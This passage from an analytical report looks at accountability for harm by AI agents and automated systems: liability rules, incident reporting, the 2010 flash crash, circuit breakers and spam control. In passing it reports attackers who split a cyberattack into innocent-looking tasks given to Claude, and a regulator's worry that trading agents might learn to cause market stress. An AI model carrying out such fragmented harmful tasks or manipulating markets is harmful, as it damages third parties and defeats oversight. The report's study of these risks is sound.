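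Srinivasan, a law student writing about liability for multi-agent systems, proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the light bulb case, these entries would show that the reader passed on the wrong number and that the buyer had instructions to check it. She also wants every agent to have an identity that others can verify, since even a perfect log is of little use to a victim who can't connect the agent to a company. Much of the technology exists already, but according to Srinivasan there is still no legal duty to use it. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for recording what agents do, and in February 2026 the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority.

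An identifier also has to be hard to share or fake. OpenAI's agents all shared one login for the package repository, so the login alone could not distinguish them. Cryptographic signatures, which email systems use to authenticate senders, would solve this by tying each message to the holder of a secret key. But a signature doesn't identify the holder or stop them from getting a new key.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this last weakness and a rule that addresses it, which is that newcomers must put up with poor treatment for a while. If established members treated newcomers well, a cheat could get the same treatment just by changing names. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group whose members meet at random and occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this rule does.

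Anyone who takes a new name loses income during this period of bad treatment. Suppose a new account earns 3 less per day than an established one for its first 20 days. Abandoning an established account then means losing 60, so someone who cheats for a gain of 50 ends up worse off if the platform always catches the cheat. But every honest newcomer loses the same 60. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee instead, which would let people trust newcomers at once but would keep out those with little to gain from joining.

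Such a waiting period makes little sense for an AI agent that exists for ten minutes, because the agent would never become established. Attaching the reputation to the person or company that launches the agent is more practical. Friedman and Resnick also described a kind of identifier that suits this well, one that is free but irreplaceable. An intermediary gives each person only one, and encryption keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. If every company had one such identifier and all its agents carried it, a ban would apply to all of that company's agents at once. Somebody would still need to check that two companies were not fronts for the same owner.

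### Liability with several companies involved

After an accident, a company might argue that its AI acted on its own and that no human is to blame. A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this argument. The law, now Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

The law removes one defence, but it doesn't make every such company liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill began with the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault.

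This last option becomes important when several companies' agents are involved. Srinivasan describes an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls a third agent from company Z. No human chose this combination, and the harm may come from the agents' interaction. None of the companies can blame the AI, but each can blame the other two, and AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide the damages among them.

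Srinivasan lists three possible liability rules. Suppose the loss is $90,000, and a court puts the companies' shares of the fault at 60%, 30% and 10%. Under proportional fault, the victim collects $54,000 from the first company, $27,000 from the second and $9,000 from the third. If the first company is bankrupt, the victim doesn't get the $54,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $90,000 from any of the three, and the company that pays has to pursue the others for their shares. This protects the victim but could leave a company with 10% of the fault paying for everything. Under the third rule, a court would presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. The victim would then need much less tracing to bring a case, and the developer would have a good reason to keep logs.

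*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also describes some ways to assign liability under existing US law without finding the exact error. If a court treats an agent as a defective product, the victim can sue any company in its supply chain. Under strict liability, the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. If a court treats the agent as providing a service, the company using it may be liable for its acts, much as an employer is for an employee's. The company may also be liable for choosing the agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. Gabison and Xian expect failure to supervise to be the more likely claim when an agent picks other agents for parts of its job. Software has features of both a product and a service, so it isn't settled how a court would classify an agent.

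### Reporting harm that builds up

None of these rules help if the authorities never learn of the harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the European Commission's draft guidelines on this requirement assume a single system failing on a single occasion. It cites a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers gave its model Claude a series of small tasks that each looked innocent. The harm came from all the tasks together, so no single event would clearly have triggered a report. The paper recommends that the guidelines cover interactions between systems and harm that accumulates, and that outsiders such as users and researchers be able to report incidents.

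The gap may be narrower than they suggest. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft covers any malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm, which could include an error that passes through several other systems first. But if 10,000 agents each work as designed and together bring down a hospital's server, no company has a malfunction to report, so the criticism is strongest for harm that has no culprit.

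Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for the many high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act to 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Separately, developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

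OpenAI disclosed the July attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider the attack reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already cited the attack as evidence that the duties to share information need strengthening.

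### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more radical claim. They present a theorem according to which nobody can divide responsibility fairly once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous, however good the logs are. Their model concerns groups in which humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a diagnostic model advises a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. They set four conditions for a fair division of responsibility:

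- Only those who contributed causally to the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome. Someone who could see only a 30% chance of it bears at most 30%.
- At least one person or agent bears a significant share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest such score among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that no member of the loop can then foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. With *n* members, the shares can add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* > 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, so the shares can't reach 100%. The threshold, 1 − 1/*n*, is the Accountability Horizon. If a group contains several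 loops, the smallest loop sets the threshold.

For a loop of three, the autonomy threshold is about 0.67. At 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% assigned to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three examples and then raise the autonomy in one of them.

| Example | Smallest loop | Threshold | Lowest autonomy | Unassigned responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
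| Hospital decisions | 3 | 0.67 | 0.175 | None |
| Financial trading | 3 | 0.67 | 0.621 | None |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 3 | 0.67 | 0.700 | 10% |
| Government offices | No loop | – | – | None |

The hospital and the original trading system fall below the threshold, and the theorem doesn't apply to the government offices, which have no loop. Only the hypothetical trading system crosses it. The autonomy scores are also made up. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's internal consistency. They have not measured the autonomy of any system in use.

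The limit on foresight is the weakest of the four conditions. Suppose a man drops a brick from a roof with a 10% chance of hitting somebody below, and it hits somebody. Under this condition he bears at most 10% of the responsibility. Nobody else contributed, so the other 90% belongs to no one, even though the case involves neither AI nor a loop. Courts don't limit responsibility this way. Under the strict and vicarious liability that Gabison and Xian describe, a company can owe all the damages without having foreseen the accident. The brick example also casts doubt on the claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold. To prove that claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1.

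A further problem is that unpredictable agents can still cause predictable harm. If the agents in a loop are so independent that nobody can guess what any of them will do next, but nine out of ten of their possible actions would crash a server, anyone could foresee a crash with 90% confidence. Yet the theorem's formula puts the limit close to zero, because the agents' autonomy is close to 1. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the ordinary probability of the outcome, but the main formula leaves it out. The theorem therefore doesn't prove impossibility for harms that are likely whatever the agents do.

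The model also assumes that the network of agents is fixed and that feedback dies down instead of growing. That excludes runaway reactions, in which each agent's response provokes a stronger one. The model fits the July attack poorly too, because the agents kept forming new connections and their message board linked them to one another, not to a human supervisor.

Tibebu and Shemtaga think that responsibility can still exist above the threshold, and they suggest assigning it to groups instead of individuals. They cite joint and several liability as a precedent, under which a court can order several companies to pay for a harm without first working out how much of it each one caused.

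## Stock market crashes and trading halts

Exchanges have dealt with harm from automated traders for longer than most platforms have, and some keep very good records. In the futures market where the crash of 6 May 2010 began, regulators could see which account made each trade. The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents, but they too acted without step-by-step direction, reacted to one another in fractions of a second and belonged to competing firms. Share values fell by roughly $1 trillion within minutes, and most of the loss was recovered by 3 p.m. that day.

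### Four and a half minutes in May 2010

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It trades on CME, a Chicago exchange. The official account is a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW, summarises the report in detail.

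Prices had been falling all day because of fears about European government debt. By early afternoon, outstanding buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company that news reports identified as Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company had once spread a sale of at least this size over five hours. This time it used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes.

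The 9% rule is less cautious than it looks. The program sells quickly only when the market is busy, but a market can be busy without many real buyers. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though nobody new wants to own any.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade constantly but hold very little at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell by about 3%. The rising volume made the fund company's program sell faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in those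 seconds, and the waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, about 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 CME's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how this circuit breaker worked. Many traders leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. The software paused trading when such a chain would have moved the price by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price soon began to rise.

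Individual shares had no such pause, and their worst falls came next. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved strangely. This was sensible for each firm, but when many of them stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers left. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40, but someone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

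### A crash without a faulty trader

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, covering over 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The researchers also found no significant change in how these traders responded to prices as the market collapsed.

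A simulation in another paper titled *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) supports this explanation. The paper modelled a market with two fast traders and a third participant representing everyone else. The fast traders sold when the price had dropped by two steps and bought when it had risen by two. A run counted as a crash if the price moved by 5% within about a minute. When the third participant was responsible for 80% of the activity, none of 100 runs crashed. At 50%, 53 did, and at 10%, 80 did. Adding selling pressure like the fund company's raised the number of crashes to 2, 68 and 92. The fast traders followed the same rules throughout, so the danger of those rules depended on the rest of the market.

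The regulators' report gave a large role to the single sale, and CME objected. The order was lawful, made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading and accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. But the fund company's sales may have set off others, so these figures don't show that the crash would have happened without it. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded from the report that "there was no one culprit". Under the legal test that Porter and colleagues recommend, the fund company, the fast traders and the firms that withdrew could all count as causes.

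The effect of the five-second pause is also uncertain. CME Group (2010) credited it with giving traders time to supply the orders that led to the recovery, and the regulators agreed that pausing a market can work. But Aldrich and colleagues found that the public record of share trades had been falling behind during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were out of date. The pause and the labelling came too close together to separate their effects in the data, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

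### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house. The CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. His method was spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) indictment, he had used it since about January 2009. He placed large sell orders at several prices above the market, and his software kept them far enough from the current price that almost nobody could accept them. The orders made it look as though many people wanted to sell, so other traders lowered their prices, and he profited from the movement.

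According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, Sarao's layered orders made up between 20% and 29% of all visible E-mini sell orders for almost two and a half hours on the day of the crash, and the price fell by 3.61%. With a second technique, he placed another 135 sell orders, for 32,046 contracts, and cancelled 132 of them.

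But if the complaint uses Chicago time, as it appears to, the layered orders ended at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He did keep using the second technique until about 2:45. Aldrich and colleagues also found similar imbalances between buy and sell orders on several days in late April, when he was apparently using the same method and no crash followed.

They then used 34 days of trading to estimate how much such orders usually moved the price. Adding 2,400 contracts, Sarao's typical amount, at the price levels he favoured was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. The market fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. An average over 34 days can't rule out a larger effect on a day when traders were very nervous. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been watching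 the orders far from the current price, and that this could have driven other traders away. Still, Sarao's conduct probably explains very little of the crash. It may have contributed more to the slower decline beforehand, but worries about Europe were pushing prices down at the same time.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint as part of a settlement described in the agency's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016). These admissions are good evidence that he spoofed, but poor evidence about the cause of the crash, because he was in no better position than anyone else to know what caused it. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* points out that proving his responsibility would require replaying the day without him.

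The time each response took differs enormously.

| Response | Time after the crash began |
|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini trading | Minutes |
| First automatic halts for single stocks | 5 weeks |
| Regulators' joint report | 21 weeks |
| Sarao's arrest | Almost 5 years |
| His guilty plea | Over 6 years |
| His sentence | Almost 10 years |

The case began with a tip from a whistleblower, according to the whistleblower's law firm, Hagens Berman. Regulators had already held the E-mini records for years by then, so the case might never have started without the tip.

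The prosecution makes more sense as a response to spoofing than as a response to the crash. According to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*, a court ordered Sarao to give up about $12.9 million in gains and pay a $25.7 million penalty, and banned him from trading. The total is about three times the gain, so by the condition pF > g it would deter only traders who expect regulators to catch them more than a third of the time, and Sarao had carried on for years. Prison could have added to the deterrent, but the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The judge gave weight to his cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). Sarao had explained his methods to prosecutors and helped them build cases against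 other traders, which may have been more useful than a longer sentence.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for single stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped nationwide for five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explained. Three erroneous trades in Washington Post Company stock set off the breaker for the first time on 16 June. This exposed a flaw in the design, which let bad trades go through and then stopped everyone else from trading.

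The replacement, known as limit up-limit down, took effect in stages from April 2013. It prevents trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% on each side for large companies, and wider for smaller companies and at certain times of day.

This would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at one cent. Suppose its recent trades had averaged $40, giving a band from $38 to $42. A wave of selling uses up all the buy orders at $38 or above. The cheapest shares on offer now cost $38, the lowest price the band allows, and nobody wants them. An order to buy at one cent is still waiting, but no exchange may execute it. If buyers take the $38 shares or the sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the stock pauses for five minutes and reopens with an auction. Sellers who need cash immediately have to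 wait, even if they would have accepted $37.

American exchanges have had separate rules for halting the whole market since the crash of October 1987, but none were triggered on 6 May 2010. Under the thresholds in use since 2013, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for at least 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

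The right length for a halt depends on what caused the fall. At their lowest on 6 May 2010, broad share indexes were down 9% to 10%, so the present rule would have closed the market for about as long as the recovery took. A short pause was apparently enough because nothing new had happened in the economy, and traders only needed to check their systems and return. An official advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

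### The halts in use

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American stocks and funds repeatedly hit their price bands. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and funds, many of them exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares but trades like a single share. Professional traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund costs $45 and its basket is worth $50, they buy the fund and sell the shares.

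That works only if traders know what the basket is worth. Many shares opened late that morning or were halted, so traders couldn't calculate its value with confidence and held back. Some funds fell by far more than the shares they owned, hit their bands, reopened with few buyers and fell again. The halts gave each stock time to recover but may have weakened the link between the funds' prices and those of their stocks. This resembles displacement, except that no one was trying to evade the rule. The exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the start of the day and how stocks reopen after a halt.

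China introduced its market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Both halts happened on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the index reached the 5% threshold at 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed at 9:57, and by 9:59 the fall had reached 7%. The authorities suspended the rule starting the next day.

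The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that a further fall of that size would lock them in until the next morning. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency, and Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the rule was removed. The episode is strong evidence that this design failed to calm the market, but weaker evidence that it caused the falls.

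In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, the American market hit its 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, but never reached 13%. The halts did not end the decline, and on 16 March the index closed about 12% down. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed trading. However, its members included the exchanges that run the halts, and there were no comparable days without a halt to measure the effect against. The market did reopen in an orderly way each time, unlike China's on 7 January.

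### The magnet effect

People suspected long before the Chinese episode that a circuit breaker could cause the fall it is meant to contain. If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it begins, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models how it could arise. Two kinds of investor disagree about a stock's prospects, and the optimists borrow money from the pessimists to buy more shares. In normal trading this is fairly safe, since an optimist can sell as soon as the price falls and repay the loan. She can't sell during a halt, so she has to clear her debts before it starts. The only buyers are the pessimists, who buy only at a price low enough to suit them.

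As a simplified example, suppose yesterday's closing price was 100, so the market halts at 93. After some bad news, the optimists think the stock is worth 96 and the pessimists think it is worth 92. Without a circuit breaker, they might trade at 95. But if a halt looks likely, the optimists have to sell, and the price moves towards the pessimists' 92. It reaches 93 on the way, so the fear of a halt causes one that the news alone would not have caused.

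In the model, volatility and trading increase sharply as the price nears the threshold, and Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing report market data that fit this. In their account, whether a halt is harmful depends on why people trade. It prevents useful trades if people mostly trade to share risk, but it can protect them from their own errors if they mostly trade on mistaken beliefs. The model's halt lasts until the end of the trading period, which is closer to China's 7% rule than to a five-second pause. A five-second pause gives traders much less reason to flee because the market reopens almost at once.

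The magnet effect is hard to test for because a price near its threshold has already been falling fast and may keep falling for the same reason. There is evidence for it from 27 October 1997, when an early version of the market-wide rule closed the New York Stock Exchange before its usual time. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found that trading there sped up as the threshold approached. In Taiwan, which limited how far a stock could move each day, Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. This fits poorly with panicked selling as the explanation and suggests that eager buyers can create the effect too.

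Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, even when prices were close to their limits. A stock that reached its limit there went into a short auction instead of a long halt. These studies suggest that the strength of the effect depends on how price limits are designed, particularly on how long traders expect to be unable to trade. But none of the studies varied only the length of the halt, and the countries differed in many other ways.

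### Knight Capital

Sometimes the culprit is obvious. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest American stockbrokers, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC's order against the firm traces the error to a routine update. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-sending servers, but a technician missed the last one. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight no longer used. When orders arrived that morning, the eighth server started this function, which kept buying and selling because it didn't register that the customers' orders had already been filled.

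Finding the fault in time was hard even inside one company. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers then started running the old function too, which made the losses worse. By the time the full explanation came, Knight had needed about $400 million from outside investors to survive.

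A rule that would have limited the damage already existed. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must block orders that would exceed a preset financial limit or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. A broker that lets customers trade through its connection must apply the checks to their orders too.

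Knight's unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The firm ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, a working limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, without anyone needing to know which server was at fault.

In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the rule. A clear rule was in place before the punishment, as Wachter and Pronovost recommended for hospitals. Knight's trading loss was far larger than the fine and was probably the stronger deterrent. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the cost of its mistake. No one bore the cost of their own mistake in this way after the 2010 crash, because the losses fell on whoever happened to sell at the wrong moment.

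### AI trading agents that act alike

Regulators now worry that AI trading agents could make a crash like that of 2010 more likely. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms might rely on a small number of AI models or data sources. Their agents could then take similar positions and sell together when the market falls. In each firm's records, the agent would appear to be managing its risk sensibly. The committee also said that an agent might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. That would be closer to Sarao's case, although investigators might struggle to prove that anyone had intended it.

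Experiments suggest that agents do not inevitably copy each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used language models in place of human traders to repeat classic studies of herding, in which each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than people do and so followed the crowd less. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd when that was the profitable choice.

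The experiments address only one source of similarity. Agents that ignore one another can still sell at the same moment if they share a model, a data feed or a set of instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira placed language models in a simulated stock market and found that they closely followed the strategies in their prompts. A thousand firms with the same prompt might therefore behave much like one large trader. Existing circuit breakers would still apply, because they respond to prices regardless of who is trading, but they act only after prices have moved. To prevent the similarity, a regulator would have to know which models and instructions the firms were using.

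## Email spam

Email began without a record of who sent each message, whereas a futures exchange records which account placed each order. For decades anyone could write any address in the "From" line, and sending a million messages cost almost nothing. Most of the burden of spam, or unsolicited bulk email, falls on the people who receive, filter and delete it, so it is an externality. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) estimated that the average user received about 80 spam messages a day and 45 legitimate ones.

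Email also has no single operator. A stock exchange can introduce a circuit breaker for all its traders, but a new rule for email works only if thousands of independent companies adopt it. This is one reason spam control began with finding the culprits.

### Blocklists and stolen computers

A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have been sending spam. When a computer tries to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up the computer's address and refuses the connection if the address is on the list. This takes little computing power because the server doesn't have to read the message.

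*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reports that blocklists and a campaign to close badly configured mail relays pushed spammers towards botnets, networks of other people's computers that criminals control through malicious software. The address on the blocklist then belongs to someone whose computer is infected, and the spammer has thousands more. At the time, a thousand of these computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. Blocking one machine stops its spam but doesn't deter spammers, who could replace it with one in Asia for a cent or less.

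Prosecutors and regulators can pursue the people behind spam instead of the machines, but only where they have jurisdiction. In October 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission shut down one large international spam network and froze its assets. Many operations were harder to reach. Levchenko and colleagues traced one Viagra advertisement that a botnet delivered in October 2010. The link led to a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a website in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the tablets arrived from India ten days later.

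### The disconnection of McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers used its servers to control six major botnets. Complaints to McColo achieved nothing. The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and on 11 November 2008 both cut it off, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

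Spam fell immediately, but estimates of the drop varied widely. The security company IronPort counted 112 billion spam messages the day after the disconnection, 41% below October's daily average of 190 billion, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, saw a fall of about 60%, and other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suspected that the lowest figures came from places that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists.

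Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit this explanation. The spam that blocklists caught fell by a larger proportion than spam overall. On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected 900,000 messages addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 such messages a day. The disconnection removed much of the spam that was easiest to block, so customers with good filters would have noticed a smaller change than the headlines suggested.

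The computers were still infected and could still receive instructions. When McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, they started sending spam again within hours. The carrier soon cut the connection, but spam began to rise two weeks after the original disconnection and took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If it fell by 60% and then climbed back steadily, the disconnection prevented a little over a month's worth of spam. That was a good result for a decision by two companies, but it would have been hard to repeat. eWeek quoted a Google employee who said the data suggested that spammers were adopting new strategies to avoid another such takedown.

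### Postage in computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed instead that every sender solve a small computational puzzle for each message. An ordinary user would hardly notice the extra computing, but a spammer would have to repeat it millions of times. The puzzles had to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many together had to take as much work per puzzle as solving one.

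Adam Back invented the best-known version, Hashcash, independently. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Sending an email with Hashcash works as follows:

1. The sender's computer writes a short text containing the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number.
2. It calculates the hash of this text. If the result begins with enough zeros, the text becomes the email's postage stamp.
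3. Otherwise, the computer changes the arbitrary number and tries again.
4. The recipient's computer calculates the hash once to check the zeros. It also checks that the stamp has the right address, is recent and hasn't appeared before.

Each additional binary zero doubles the average number of attempts needed to make a stamp. A stamp with 20 zeros takes about a million attempts to make and one to check. Because the recipient's address is part of the text, a spammer needs a new stamp for every recipient.

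Laurie and Clayton calculated how long each stamp would have to take to compute. They estimated that buying and running a computer cost no more than $1 a day, and assumed that a spammer would want to earn another $1. Advertisers were then paying about 0.005 cents per message, so each computer had to send 40,000 messages a day to bring in $2. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, a stamp that took just over two seconds would keep each computer below 40,000 messages.

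But if spam became scarcer, advertisers might pay more. Spammers once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message. At that price, and with an estimated three sales per 100,000 messages, an advertiser would spend $33.33 per sale. Some sellers could afford this, such as those charging $59.95 for fake medicines that cost them $2.50. At 0.1 cents per message, a spammer would earn $2 from only 2,000 messages, so each stamp would have to take 43 seconds.

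This still assumes that spammers buy their own computers. Laurie and Clayton next supposed that spammers controlled a million stolen computers and that the goal was to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. To meet that goal, each stolen computer would have to be limited to 250 messages a day, so each stamp would have to take 346 seconds, or almost six minutes, to compute.

That would have been unworkable for legitimate senders. The average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and would have spent nearly six hours making stamps. In records covering about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than 250 emails a day. About 13% would have exceeded the roughly 11 emails an hour that a computer could stamp, because many people switch their computers on, send a batch of messages and switch them off again, whereas stolen computers can work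 around the clock.

Proof-of-work fails as a corrective charge because spammers can shift the burden to the owners of hijacked computers, who supply the processing time, probably without noticing. Honest senders have only their own machines. According to CircleID, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers made proof-of-work unusable against spam.

Back objected that Laurie and Clayton had ignored a milder version, in which senders solve a puzzle only when they first write to someone. In *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Laurie accepted that this might change the numbers but said it would add a lot of complications. Camp and Liu proposed combining proof-of-work with reputation. Most computers on the internet send no email, and when one suddenly starts, the chance that it is sending spam is over 95%. Established senders could therefore be given easy puzzles and newcomers hard ones, much like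 the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe. But such a scheme has to recognise established senders reliably, which email systems could not yet do. Proof-of-work has since been used against AI crawlers.

### The banks that took the money

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that would be harder to replace than a computer. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam and ordered drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software from sites the links led to. Most spammers were advertisers working on commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale. The companies that paid them ran the shops and arranged for banks to accept card payments.

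Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. This estimate assumes that every site belonging to a seller used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases. Sellers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and buy a domain name for less than $1, but a new bank account took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks on a regularly updated list. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list faster than the sellers could open new accounts.

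Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Some spam, such as phishing, also doesn't depend on card payments, because it tricks people into revealing passwords or other private information.

In practice, the owners of the copied brands bought goods from a suspect site to find out which bank processed the payment, then complained to Visa or MasterCard. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the card company would then warn the bank, which could dispute the complaint or act on it. A bank that did neither faced escalating fines.

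Several of the same researchers studied the results in *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). They followed 40 sellers for two years and successfully placed 429 orders with them. When a seller stopped using a payment account, the researchers recorded what happened at the next purchase. The table uses their counts to compare accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that had not.

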